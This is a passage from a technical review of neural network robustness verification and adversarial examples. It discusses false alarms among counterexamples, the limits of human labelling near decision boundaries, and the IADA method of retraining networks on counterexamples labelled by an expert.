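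They used other classifiers in place of the expert, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label entered the acceptable set if at least three of the nine, or four of the thirteen, chose it. If no label had enough votes, they lowered the threshold one vote at a time, and at a threshold of one they took the label with the highest confidence.

By this test, 190 of the 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of the 2,231 from CIFAR-10 (3.4%) were false alarms. The rates that Afzal and colleagues quote, 6.9% and 1.95%, match only the results for the first network for each data set, with changes of up to 0.03. They then reviewed those two networks' counterexamples by hand.

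| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False alarms according to the classifiers | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, false alarms that the researchers confirmed | 35 | 8 |
| False alarms that the classifiers missed | 44 | 27 |
| All false alarms according to the researchers | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The published MNIST rate is 12.86%, which doesn't follow from the counts. The team's own figure for real errors, 88.63%, agrees with 11.4%.

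The classifiers missed more than half of the false alarms on MNIST and more than three quarters on CIFAR-10, which is a reason for caution about replacing the expert with models. The manual check also has a weakness, because the judges were the researchers, who presumably knew the network's answer. It is easier to see a 6 in a smudged 0 when you know the network classified it as a 6.

Still, a rate of around one in ten is plausible. In the CIFAR-10 attack study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the model and most of the human labellers made the same "wrong" choice on roughly 280 of the 2,629 images, or about 11%. That study used a far stronger model and a different method, so the close match is partly luck.

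### Searching only for clear errors

The acceptable set can also steer the search. Let $E(x)$ be the set of labels that the classifiers accept for the seed. Instead of asking for any change of answer, Afzal and colleagues ask the verifier for an $x'$ in the region such that

$$\text{for some } i \notin E(x): \quad f_i(x') \ge f_j(x') \ \text{ for every } j \in E(x),$$

where $f_i$ is the model's score for label $i$. In other words, some unacceptable label must score at least as high as every acceptable one. For a 7 that could pass for a 1, the ordinary search returned an image that the network calls a 1. The restricted search returned one that it calls an 8, which nobody could defend.

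The team repeated the manual check on the first MNIST network. The restricted search found 682 counterexamples, of which 22 were false alarms. The false-alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 3.2%, and the number of real errors rose from 616 to 660. An expert reading the new batch would therefore waste less time on false alarms.

Afzal and colleagues conclude that ordinary local robustness is too strict, so a model that should pass verification can fail it. Their counts support this only weakly. The relaxed rule raised the number of seeds with a proof from 294 to 307, out of 993. When a false alarm disappeared, the verifier usually found a real error in the same region, so the original verdict against the network was mostly right even if the image given as a counterexample was a poor one.

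The restricted search is flawed because it fixes the acceptable set at the seed. Suppose the seed could be a 1 or a 7, and a small change makes it an unmistakable 1. If the network answers 7, the search accepts the answer, although an expert would not. Conversely, if a clear 3 turns into a 5 and the network answers 5, the search still returns the image as a counterexample, because 5 was not acceptable for the seed. This probably explains some of the 22 remaining false alarms.

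The query joins several conditions on the output with "or", and the stress-testing study found a bug in how a popular verifier handled such conditions. The tool reported proofs of robustness for networks that were not robust. The bug was later fixed, but it is still worth trying an unusual query first on a network with a known error.

An expert could instead write the sets by class, before any search. Afzal and colleagues compare their rule with affinity robustness, which Leino and Fredrikson proposed in 2021 and in which the expert lists groups of labels that the model may confuse. This takes very little expert time, but if 4 and 9 are in the same group, confusing them doesn't count as an error even when the digit in the image is clear.

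### Generators that redraw the input

Software testers often search well beyond a small region around the seed, where the correct label changes much more often. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied five programs that generate failing inputs for image classifiers. They ran all five on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, and four of them on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Every digit seed was a 5 and every ImageNet seed was a pizza. The classifier under test gave every generated image a label different from its seed's.

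The researchers then recruited 220 people online and had two of them label each image or mark it as not belonging to the task. The table shows how often a valid image, one that people could assign to a class, still had the seed's label.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting and small patches | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Faint noise on the pixels | 99% | 50% | 95% |
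| Sinvad | The code from which a generative model draws the image | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | The digit's outline, as a line drawing | 93% | 9% | not run |

A generative model is a network that learns to produce new images like those in its training data. It makes each image from a short list of numbers, and a small change to the list can alter the whole shape of a digit. The method is attractive because the images look natural. People found the house numbers Sinvad generated perfectly legible 90% of the time, but hardly ever read them as a 5.

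Riccio and Tonella recorded whether the seed's label survived, not whether the classifier's new answer was right. The figure of 9% is therefore the share of Sinvad's valid images that were true adversaries. The share of real errors could be a good deal higher, because the classifier may also be wrong about images whose label changed, as when a 5 has become a 1 and the classifier says 3.

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validators. Each trains a network to compress and rebuild the images that the classifier learned from, and rejects a new image if the network rebuilds it badly. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched people's on 78%. Both accepted every ImageNet picture from Sinvad, although people rejected four of the ten pictures on which they agreed with one another. The two validators also rejected almost all of DeepJanus's black-and-white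 house numbers, most of which people could read. The validators only test whether an image looks like the training data, so a 5 that has become a natural-looking 1 passes.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), a later study with 364 participants, compared newer generative models, including Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. It used the same search procedure for every model. The search starts from a seed that the classifier labels correctly, makes 25 random variations of the underlying numbers, keeps those with the smallest margin, and recombines and varies them again. If a round brings no progress, the random changes get larger. The search stops at the first image on which the classifier's answer changes, or after 250 rounds.

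Across all models and tasks, the searches produced 1,819 images on which the classifier's answer changed. Both assessors recognised 1,177 of them as belonging to the task, and 634 of those kept the seed's label. So only about a third of the apparent failures were confirmed as true adversaries. The share of valid images that kept their label varied a lot by task, with 70% for pizzas and 41% for house numbers. This may be because one stroke can turn a digit into another, while a pizza has to change a lot before it becomes something else.

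The search procedure probably makes counterexamples that aren't real errors more common. It looks for any image that changes the classifier's answer, and the easiest way to change a good classifier's answer is to change the digit. The same should happen with any search that has enough freedom to alter the image. As a model improves, small changes stop affecting its answer, and a larger share of the images the search returns will be ones whose correct label has changed.

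### Errors that leave the answer unchanged

The 3 that turned into a 5 is the opposite error, in which the correct label changes and the model's does not. Tramèr and colleagues describe when it must occur. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different correct label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\},$$

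where $y$ is the seed's label and $\bot$ marks garbage. If ε is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the region contains an input with a new correct label. A model that is locally robust at $x$ still gives that input the old one. A proof of robustness on this region is therefore also a proof that the model is wrong somewhere in it.

Computing $\varepsilon^*(x)$ requires the oracle, but any nearby image of another class sets an upper limit on it. The team used this idea to build its test images. For a given 8, a program slightly shifted and rotated training images with other labels and picked the closest, such as a 3. It then grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some of the clusters into the 8, to keep the change small. People then judged whether the digit had changed. In 55 of 100 cases, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. These changes typically affected about 25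 of the 784 pixels.

An ordinary network gave the new label to 80% of the images that people relabelled. The rates for five networks built to withstand attacks ranged from 27% to 58%, though two of the five were designed to withstand other kinds of change.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can ignore such changes and still score 99% on ordinary test images because MNIST's digits are so uniform. The number of bright pixels should reveal little about whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even when every pixel shifts by 0.4. A network can therefore use this number to satisfy the robustness formula and pass the test set while relying too little on the strokes that distinguish an 8. When the team also trained networks on shifted and rotated digits, those networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than the ordinary network did.

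Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looks for images that show nothing recognisable but keep their label. His program changes each image by at least a given amount while keeping the model's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network stayed at 100% accuracy with almost total confidence, while a separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the images. Five people in a pilot study also did worse than the attacked network, but that is a very small sample. Random noise of the same size made the images even harder for the second network to recognise, so the attack is not especially effective at making images unrecognisable. Because the attacked network's confidence never dropped, detectors based on confidence flagged none of the images.

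Such images are not rare. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a cat, then repeated this many times. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 independent directions out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of any one class vary in about 10 to 20. People would also accept drawings and badly damaged photographs as cats, but including those would not bring the second figure close to 3,060. Across 18 networks, the number of directions fell as robustness rose, but even the most robust networks had far more than real photographs do.

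An expert should therefore see some inputs on which the model's answer did not change. Inputs that a program has pushed from the seed towards another class are a better choice than random ones, which would be of little use. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 per pixel makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, while random noise of that size adds nothing meaningful.

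### Robust models and human categories

One might hope that a robust model at least draws its categories roughly where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used images designed to make the classifiers disagree. For each image they picked two models and two classes, such as "lion" for one model and "race car" for the other. A program then adjusted the input of an image generator to minimise

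$$-\log p_1(A \mid x) - \log p_2(B \mid x),$$

where $p_1(A \mid x)$ is the probability that one model gives to its assigned class $A$, and $p_2(B \mid x)$ is the other model's probability for $B$. The sum is near zero only when both models are confident and they contradict each other. With six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, this gave 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two classes, ten for each image.

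On the images made to expose its errors, each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same image matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The coin-toss result is less striking than it looks, because the design forces it on average. The two models give opposite answers to a question with two options, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four models has to be about 50%, however good they are. The experiment can still show whether people agree with one model more than the others. If one of the four had drawn its categories where people do, it would have scored about 86% and the others would have scored less, but none did. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the models scored between 45% and 55%.

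A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of the 17 agreed with people more often.

These images aren't strictly counterexamples, because they are far from any real photograph and no specification covers them. People also had to choose one of two classes, even for images that are hard to describe as anything, so a "neither" button would probably have lowered the agreement among them. But the results suggest that asking people is worthwhile when good models disagree, because people usually agree with each other and none of the models reliably predicts their answer.

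### Inputs on the boundary

People are much less reliable when an input lies on the border between two of their own categories. Lang and Baum had this problem in 1992, when they tried to teach a network to recognise handwritten digits with an algorithm that made up its own questions. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the algorithm typically asked about a blurred image halfway between two digits, such as a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) adds that combining two digits often produced something unrecognisable.

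The algorithm's questions were reasonable for an oracle that never makes mistakes. To find where the 5s end and the 7s begin, one can take an example of each, ask for the label of the midpoint, and repeat on the half where the label changes. Each answer halves the remaining distance, but each question is harder for a person than the last.

The images from a robustness search are usually easier to judge than Lang and Baum's, because the search starts from a real image and stays close to it. But the closest counterexample to a seed image always lies on the model's decision boundary, so how hard it is to judge depends on where that boundary lies relative to people's. If a faint smudge makes a poor model classify a 3 as an 8, the image is still plainly a 3 and the expert can judge it in a second. A good model may change its label only when the loops of the 3 have nearly closed, and then the expert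 may not know which digit it is either. The images should therefore get harder to judge as the model improves, and the expert's answers will become less consistent just when they matter most for placing the boundary.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected modern evidence on a much larger scale. They guided an image generator to produce digits that one network could not clearly assign to either of two labels, or that two networks labelled differently. Of 400 people recruited, 154 failed the attention checks. The other 246 gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images, or about six per image. Their answers were clearly divided on more than half of the images.

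A network's uncertainty about an image was a poor predictor of people's uncertainty. For one standard network, the correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08, though this figure may have been lowered by using only images near some network's decision boundary. After the network was trained further on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. A near tie between a model's top two scores therefore doesn't show that an expert will find the image difficult.

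Some of the disagreement between people is stable. Wei and colleagues adjusted a separate network to each participant, and it predicted that person's choices about five percentage points better than a network trained on everyone's answers, with an improvement for 241 of the 246 participants. People apparently differ in where they place the border between a 5 and a 7, so asking someone else is more informative than asking the same person again, who would often give the same answer.

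Angluin and colleagues responded to Lang and Baum's failure by letting the oracle answer "I don't know". In the lenient version of their model, the final classifier may give those inputs any label, because its choice doesn't matter if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7. They prove that some classes of logical formula remain efficiently learnable under these rules, even when an adversary chooses which questions go unanswered. Wrong answers are harder to handle. Any class that can be learned efficiently despite wrong answers can also be learned with "I don't know", but the team left the converse open. For one class, they show that the number of questions grows far faster when answers can be wrong. These results are about formulas, not images, but they support a rule that experts in the loop should never be forced to guess.

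When an expert is unsure how to label an image, a set of possible labels is more useful than "I don't know". If the expert writes {5, 7}, then 5 and 7 both count as correct answers, and 3 is still an error. The set records the expert's judgement, though how to retrain on such an image is a separate problem.

With several readers, the set of acceptable labels depends on the rule for combining their answers. Suppose that of ten people, six read a 5, three a 7 and one a 2. A simple majority gives {5}. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement, which gives no label. The threshold of about 30% that Afzal and colleagues applied to their classifiers gives {5, 7}, which seems the best description of the image. If the model answered 7, that would be an error under the majority rule and a false alarm under the 30% rule.

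Two readers are too few to reveal such a split. If they come from a population that splits in the same way, they will disagree 54% of the time, and both studies of test generators would then exclude the image from their count of preserved labels. In another 36% of cases, both readers will say 5, and the image will count as a clear 5.

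## Retraining on counterexamples labelled by an expert

An expert's label for a counterexample improves the model only if the model is trained on it. Most robustness training, however, uses no expert and assumes that perturbing an input never changes its correct label.

### Training that never asks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its loss L small on labelled examples. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Min-max adversarial training adds a search inside this process:

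$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbf{E}_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_0}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $D_0$ is the training set, $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over it, and $\delta_i$ is a change to example $x_i$ of at most ε per coordinate. The inner step looks for the change that makes the network perform worst, usually with a gradient attack. The outer step trains the network to give the changed example its original label.

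The formula applies the seed's label $y_i$ to the whole region. Suppose the region around a 3 includes some images that people read as a 5. If the network correctly outputs 5 on one of them, its loss against the label 3 is very high, so the search moves toward that image and the training then teaches the network to output 3 instead. This is probably part of why the robust networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested kept outputting 3.

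Certified training has the same weakness. It uses a verifier's bounds instead of an attack and minimises the worst loss that the bounds allow, but it still measures that loss against the seed's label.

### The IADA algorithm

Liu and Liu call their alternative Iterative Adversarial Data Augmentation, or IADA. Its objective also has two levels, but the inner one produces labelled data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbf{E}_{(x,y)\in D_0\cup D_{adv}} L(f_\theta(x),y), \qquad D_{adv}=\{(x',\mathrm{label}(x'))\}.$$

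Each $x'$ is a counterexample found near a seed $x_0$, and label(x′) should be its correct label, whatever the seed's was. The search for $x'$ is

$$\min_{x'}\lVert x_0-x'\rVert_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_0-x'\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad f_\theta(x')\ne f_\theta(x_0).$$

IADA looks for the closest counterexample, while min-max training looks for the worst one. Liu and Liu think the worst-case search can be too aggressive and reduce accuracy. They also use the distance from the seed to the counterexample to measure the network's weakness, since a network is unreliable at a seed if a tiny change to the seed changes its answer.

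The revised algorithm keeps three data sets. $D_0$ holds the original examples, $D_0'$ holds counterexamples labelled by the expert, and $D_{adv}$ (now defined more narrowly than in the formula) holds counterexamples with pseudo-labels copied from the seed. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Put all the original examples in a queue at level 0. A counterexample found from one of them will have level 1, one found from that will have level 2, and so on.
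2. Train the network, pausing for a round of searching at intervals set by a number r.
3. At the start of each round, empty $D_{adv}$.
4. Take a seed from the queue. The lowest level goes first and, within a level, the seed with the smallest distance to a counterexample. One round handles at most C seeds.
5. Search for the closest counterexample within ε. If there is none, drop the seed and take the next.
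6. If the counterexample is more than a distance d from its seed, ask the expert. Liu and Liu call this test the scheduler. If the expert gives a label, store the counterexample in $D_0'$ and put both it and the seed in the queue.
7. Otherwise copy the seed's label, store the counterexample in $D_{adv}$, and return only the seed to the queue.
8. Continue training on all three sets, and stop when the queue is empty or the training has run its full length.

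Step 5 permanently removes a seed from the queue the first time it passes, although later training may move the decision boundary back towards it. An empty queue therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished network is robust at every seed. That guarantee requires running the verifier again at the end.

Step 7 also assigns the seed's label, until the next round, to counterexamples that the expert looked at and could not label. This turns "I can't tell" into a definite answer, so it would be safer to leave them out. If the expert can name a set of acceptable labels, such as {5, 7}, the network could train on the loss $-\log(p_5+p_7)$, where $p_5$ and $p_7$ are the network's probabilities for those labels. This penalises an answer of 3 without forcing a choice between 5 and 7.

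In the workshop version of *IADA*, Liu and Liu (2021) also had the scheduler use a group of networks to judge whether a counterexample was meaningful. An arm path that no human joint could follow, for example, would not be meaningful. The scheduler in the revised version uses only distance.

### Three questions on a line

A one-dimensional example shows how the loop can correct a boundary. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "reaching" below 0.50 and "assembling" above it. The two seeds are 0.30 (reaching) and 0.90 (assembling), and the network's boundary is at 0.36. Let ε be 0.1 and d be 0.01.

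The closest counterexample to 0.30 is at 0.36. The expert labels it "reaching", and retraining moves the boundary to, say, 0.45. The search then starts from 0.36 and finds 0.45, which the expert also labels "reaching". Retraining moves the boundary to 0.54. From 0.45 the search finds 0.54, which the expert labels "assembling". A network that fits all the labels must now have its boundary between 0.45 and 0.54, so it is at most 0.05 from the right place.

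Min-max training with the same ε covers only 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.80 to 1, so the boundary could end up anywhere between 0.40 and 0.80. Raising ε to 0.3 closes this gap but fixes the boundary at 0.60, so the network learns the wrong label for inputs between 0.50 and 0.60.

The last question also revealed a type of error that a search for changed answers normally misses. Between 0.50 and 0.54, the correct label had changed but the network's answer had not. IADA found this error because the network's boundary was within ε of a labelled point. If the boundary had been further away, the search would have returned nothing.

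Liu and Liu say that the added data will converge on the true decision boundary, but the workshop version leaves the proof for future work. When the input is a single number, a few questions to the expert are enough to locate the boundary. The assembly network described below takes ten positions of two wrists, or at least 40 numbers, so its boundary has at least 39 dimensions. Asking the expert about just two points along each dimension would take about 550 billion questions. In practice the network has to generalise from far fewer, and how well it does so has to be tested by experiment.

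With d set to zero, the expert labels every counterexample. Liu and Liu compare this case to data aggregation in imitation learning, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. Its small mistakes take it into situations that the expert's demonstrations never covered, such as being too near the kerb. In data aggregation, the program therefore drives, the expert gives the right action for each point, and the program retrains on all the answers so far. In both methods, the expert labels inputs that depend on the current model's mistakes, but IADA's inputs are artificial and may never occur, whereas those in data aggregation are situations the program actually reached.

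### How wrong labels spread

IADA deletes the pseudo-labels in every round because some of them may be wrong, and it never searches outward from a point that has one. Suppose that a copied label is right 90% of the time, independently at each step. If the program could search from pseudo-labelled points, a chain of five copies would be right at every step with probability

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59.$$

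With only two possible labels, the last copied label would be right 66% of the time, because a second change can cancel the first. Under IADA's rule, every copied label is one step from a label that a person gave or checked, so it stays right 90% of the time however far the search goes. The 90% is only an illustration, and assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. Labels change at the true boundary, and the search is heading there, so later copies are probably less accurate than earlier ones.

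On the line, copying would have labelled 0.54 as reaching. The boundary would then have moved to about 0.63, and later copied labels would have pushed it further until the seed at 0.90 stopped it.

The rule does not protect against the expert's mistakes. If the expert wrongly labels 0.54 as "reaching", that label goes into $D_0'$, and no later step removes it. The point then serves as a seed, and in every round the program may copy its label onto new points up to 0.01 away. A correct answer at 0.63 would stop the drift, but the network would still learn the wrong label at 0.54. This is a serious weakness because the search keeps leading to the border between two categories, where people's answers are least consistent.

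*Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, a set of slides (Liu, 2023), gives some direct evidence that wrong labels do harm. It includes results for ILP, a form of adversarial training that uses no expert. On the task of predicting what a worker is doing, ILP's accuracy peaked at 84.06% after 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then fell to 68.56% after 4,000 and 58.52% after 5,000, while IADA reached 92.03%. On handwritten digits, however, ILP did better than ordinary training.

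Liu attributes the collapse to the labels, because a small change is more likely to alter the meaning of a wrist movement than that of a digit. The explanation is plausible, and the collapse is hard to explain otherwise. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because IADA also searches outward from the points it adds. Running IADA with every label copied would show how much of the gain comes from the expert.

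### The two experiments

Liu and Liu tested the revised method on two tasks in which a robot has to work out what a person wants. In the first, a person builds an object from Lego pieces while a camera records 30 frames a second. The network's input is the last ten positions of both wrists, about a third of a second of movement. It classifies the person's action as assembling, reaching for a piece, retrieving one, or doing something irrelevant. In the second, the network is given an image of a person near a robot and predicts whether the person is asking for a tool. For certified training, both tasks used a 2018 method by Wong and Kolter.

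| | Assembly | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two recordings of one person | 6.25% of the images, about 50 |
| Test data | A third recording, about 916 frames | About 750 images |
| Network | One hidden layer of 32 units | Two convolution layers and two ordinary ones |
| Largest change, ε | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Expert asked beyond d | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Interval between rounds, r | 500 | 100 |
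| Seeds per round, C | 5,000 | 300 |
| Epochs | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 81.55% | 86.53% |
| Accuracy, certified training | 83.95% | 87.73% |
| Accuracy, IADA | 92.03% | 90.93% |

The sizes marked "about" are inferred from the published percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of frames out of 916 and of images out of 750.

In the assembly task, IADA's final accuracy was 10.5 points higher than that of ordinary training. But ordinary training had reached 85.92% after 1,000 epochs and then got worse, because the network began to overfit its small training set. An engineer monitoring accuracy on held-out data would have stopped at 1,000 epochs, and IADA's gain over that checkpoint is 6.1 points.

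The 6.1-point gain amounts to 56 of 916 frames, or less than two seconds of video. The frames also aren't independent. Each input shares nine of its ten positions with the next, so a single misread gesture can cause a long run of errors. All the data come from one person doing one task. The gain may well be real, but half a minute of video is weak evidence for it.

The handover result is a little firmer. IADA got 33 more images right than ordinary training and 24 more than certified training, and its accuracy was still rising when the training stopped. Only 10% of the training images, probably about five, show the person on the robot's left. The comparison with certified training means little here, though, because Liu and Liu had to set its ε to one millionth, which protects against almost nothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about four thousand times smaller than the smallest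 brightness step an ordinary image file can store. Larger values of ε gave worse results, which is a fair sign that fixed labels cause trouble on this task.

Both results measure accuracy on unmodified test data, so they don't show whether the networks became more robust. The workshop paper does measure robustness. Liu and Liu trained small networks on 500 to 3,000 MNIST images and computed the average distance from a test image to its closest counterexample, counting misclassified images as zero. With 3,000 images, IADA raised this distance from 0.0072 to 0.0149, the 107% improvement reported in the abstract. With 500 images and 2,000 epochs, it rose by only 9%. Certified training achieved a larger distance than IADA in four of the six settings, but IADA was more accurate in all six. This is roughly what one would expect, since IADA is meant to put the boundary in the right place, not simply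 push it away from the seeds.

### Better questions or just more labels?

IADA gives the network extra labelled data, which usually helps however the points are chosen. One experiment in the workshop paper separates the effect of having more data from the effect of choosing the points, using an artificial problem with two-dimensional inputs and two classes. A program that labelled points using the true boundary stood in for the expert. Starting from 500 points, IADA added about 5,000 counterexamples over 50,000 epochs and reached 99.51% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 98.99% with the same number of randomly chosen extra points and 97.78% without them. Most of the gain therefore came from having more labels, although choosing the points well halved the remaining errors. Certified training with the random points reached 99.39%, very close to IADA, and did slightly better than IADA in a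 shorter run that started from 1,000 points.

The choice of points should matter more when the original data has gaps. *Data-Efficient Behavior Prediction for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, 2021), the first author's master's thesis, repeats the artificial problem with 450 points of one class and 50 of the other, with those 50 taken from only half of each area where their class occurs. Ordinary training reached at most 93.81% and certified training at most 93.48%. IADA reached 99.54%, because it could work outward from the labelled half of each area into the missing half. This is the best case for the method, but the experiment doesn't compare it with adding random points, which would also have landed in the missing halves.

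The same group later used IADA on a working robot. In *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a robot arm hold a heavy container while a person pushed twelve blocks through holes in its four sides. The robot predicted which block the person was reaching for and turned the container to the correct side. Two people provided the training data, and they and three others tested the system. Work went about 15–20% faster than when people steered the robot themselves. That is encouraging for a network trained on four demonstrations, but the speedup reflects the whole system, which was also given the permitted order of assembly. A comparison with the same robot using an ordinarily trained network would show IADA's contribution more clearly.

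### What the expert's labels cost

Liu and Liu concede that the method takes extra human effort, and the settings give upper limits on it. If r counts epochs, the assembly task had about ten rounds of up to 5,000 searches each, and the handover task had about fifteen rounds of up to 300. An expert who spent five seconds judging every result would need about 70 hours for the assembly task and 6 hours for the handover task. The true numbers are probably much lower, since some searches find nothing and the scheduler copies the labels of the closest counterexamples.

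But the expert should have to label a larger share of the counterexamples as training goes on. Early on, many counterexamples lie within d of their seeds and don't need the expert's label. Once the network is robust to such tiny changes, the closest remaining counterexample is more often beyond d, and the expert has to label it.

IADA is also slow to train. In Liu's thesis, it took 5 to 7 times as long as the other methods on the artificial problem, about 20 times as long on MNIST and about 100 times as long on the assembly task. On the last two, searching and labelling took more than 85% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to IADA because its verifier ran in a different programming language from the rest of the code, and communication between the two added time. The thesis also says human labelling took the most time on the artificial problem, which is odd because a program assigned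 those labels.

Labelling was hard because the expert saw each altered wrist path drawn over a still photograph, which hides movement towards or away from the camera. The thesis calls the labels subjective and shows three paths that the expert could not label. It suggests generating a short video for each path and letting the expert create new labels. Both ideas are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with Liu and Liu's assumption that the expert knows the truth.

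Recording more data would also be an alternative, and would take less work, but the experiments leave it out. The thesis describes 45 recordings of 30 to 90 seconds each, in which three people did five tasks three times each. The assembly experiment used three of them. A fourth would have taken about a minute to record, and a person can label many frames at once, since an action such as reaching usually lasts for many frames. Synthetic counterexamples make more sense where real data is dangerous or impossible to collect, or where the aim is to withstand small disturbances that no reasonable number of recordings would cover.

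### Labels from a generator

A program that draws the input itself may also be able to supply the correct label. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built a generator that places one to three cars on photographs of roads. Fourteen numbers control the background, the cars and their positions, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the generator positions the cars, it can label their locations exactly. For each road, people first mark where a car may stand and how large it should look at each end.

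Dreossi and colleagues trained the detector under test, squeezeDet, on 1,500 such images. On 750 new ones, it had a precision of 98.5% (the share of its detections that were cars) and a recall of 98.4% (the share of cars that it found). Yet random sampling found many images on which it did badly, and its precision on a test set of those was 61.7%. They then added 750 counterexamples to the training data and retrained the detector. Its average precision over several test sets of counterexamples rose by 14 to 16 points, depending on how they had searched for counterexamples. Cropping, flipping and blurring the original images, the usual way to enlarge a data set, raised it by 5 points.

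The comparison favours the counterexamples, because they are new scenes and the cropped images are not. Adding 750 randomly chosen new scenes would have been a better control. In Liu and Liu's artificial problem, adding new examples at random produced most of the gain.

Repeating the loop made errors harder to find. Generating counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the team gave up on the fourth after more than 50. They treat this as informal evidence that the detector was improving, which seems fair. But each cycle could also undo some earlier progress. In the third cycle, the best mix of old and new images raised precision on the latest counterexamples from 53% to 88%, but precision on those from the first cycle fell from 86% to 84%. With another mix, precision on the first cycle's counterexamples fell to 71%. Old counterexamples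 are therefore worth keeping as a permanent test, and IADA, which discards a seed once it has passed, would benefit from one too.

Dreossi and colleagues also found that people can help by interpreting patterns in the failures, as well as by labelling. Their program records the features of every failure in a table and looks for recurring combinations, such as a white car driving away from the camera on a forest road, which a person can read in seconds. Focusing the search on these combinations produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling.

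The method works only where someone can build a generator that produces inputs with known labels. A program can label an image with the position of a car it placed on the road, but if it alters a recorded wrist movement, it can't determine what the worker now intends.

### Copying every label

*On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (Spiegelman, Amir and Katz, 2025), the closest recent successor to IADA, goes back to copying labels. It adds a verifier to ordinary active learning. For each image that a person has just labelled, the verifier looks for up to ten counterexamples. After each one, the program excludes a small area around it so that the next search has to find something different. Each counterexample gets the label that the person gave the original image. Spiegelman and colleagues believe they are the first to use a verifier's counterexamples in active learning,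 but IADA did so four years earlier.

Each method's score is its accuracy averaged over the labelling rounds, from 0 to 1. With BADGE, an established way of picking images, adding the verifier's counterexamples raised the score on MNIST from 0.825 to 0.874, while adding those from a simple one-step gradient attack raised it to 0.871. On CIFAR-10, the verifier's counterexamples raised the score from 0.372 to 0.382, while the attack's lowered it to 0.364. Across three ways of picking images and three data sets, the verifier beat the attack in six of nine comparisons. Its advantage is small, and it is doubtful whether it justifies the extra computation on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images.

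These results fit what Liu and Liu saw on digits. A slight change to a small image seldom alters the correct label, so copying ten labels for each one that a person gives can still be of net benefit. But when the verifier finds no counterexample, the program enlarges ε and tries again until time runs out. As the network becomes more robust, the search moves further from the original image, and a copied label is more likely to be wrong. IADA's scheduler, which refers counterexamples beyond a set distance to a person, would be a natural safeguard.

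Retraining on counterexamples may not produce a network that a verifier can certify, whoever supplies the labels. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on networks that control machines, reports that certification remains difficult with counterexamples alone, and recommends certified training. The trainer splits the region into pieces, minimises the verifier's bounds on each, and keeps the counterexamples as an extra check. In control, the required condition is usually a formula that either holds or fails at each point, so there is no label that could change within the region. A classifier trained this way would again learn the seed's label for the whole region, so an expert would first have to confirm that the region is small enough for that label to apply throughout.

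## People as attackers, alone, with tools and beside automated attackers

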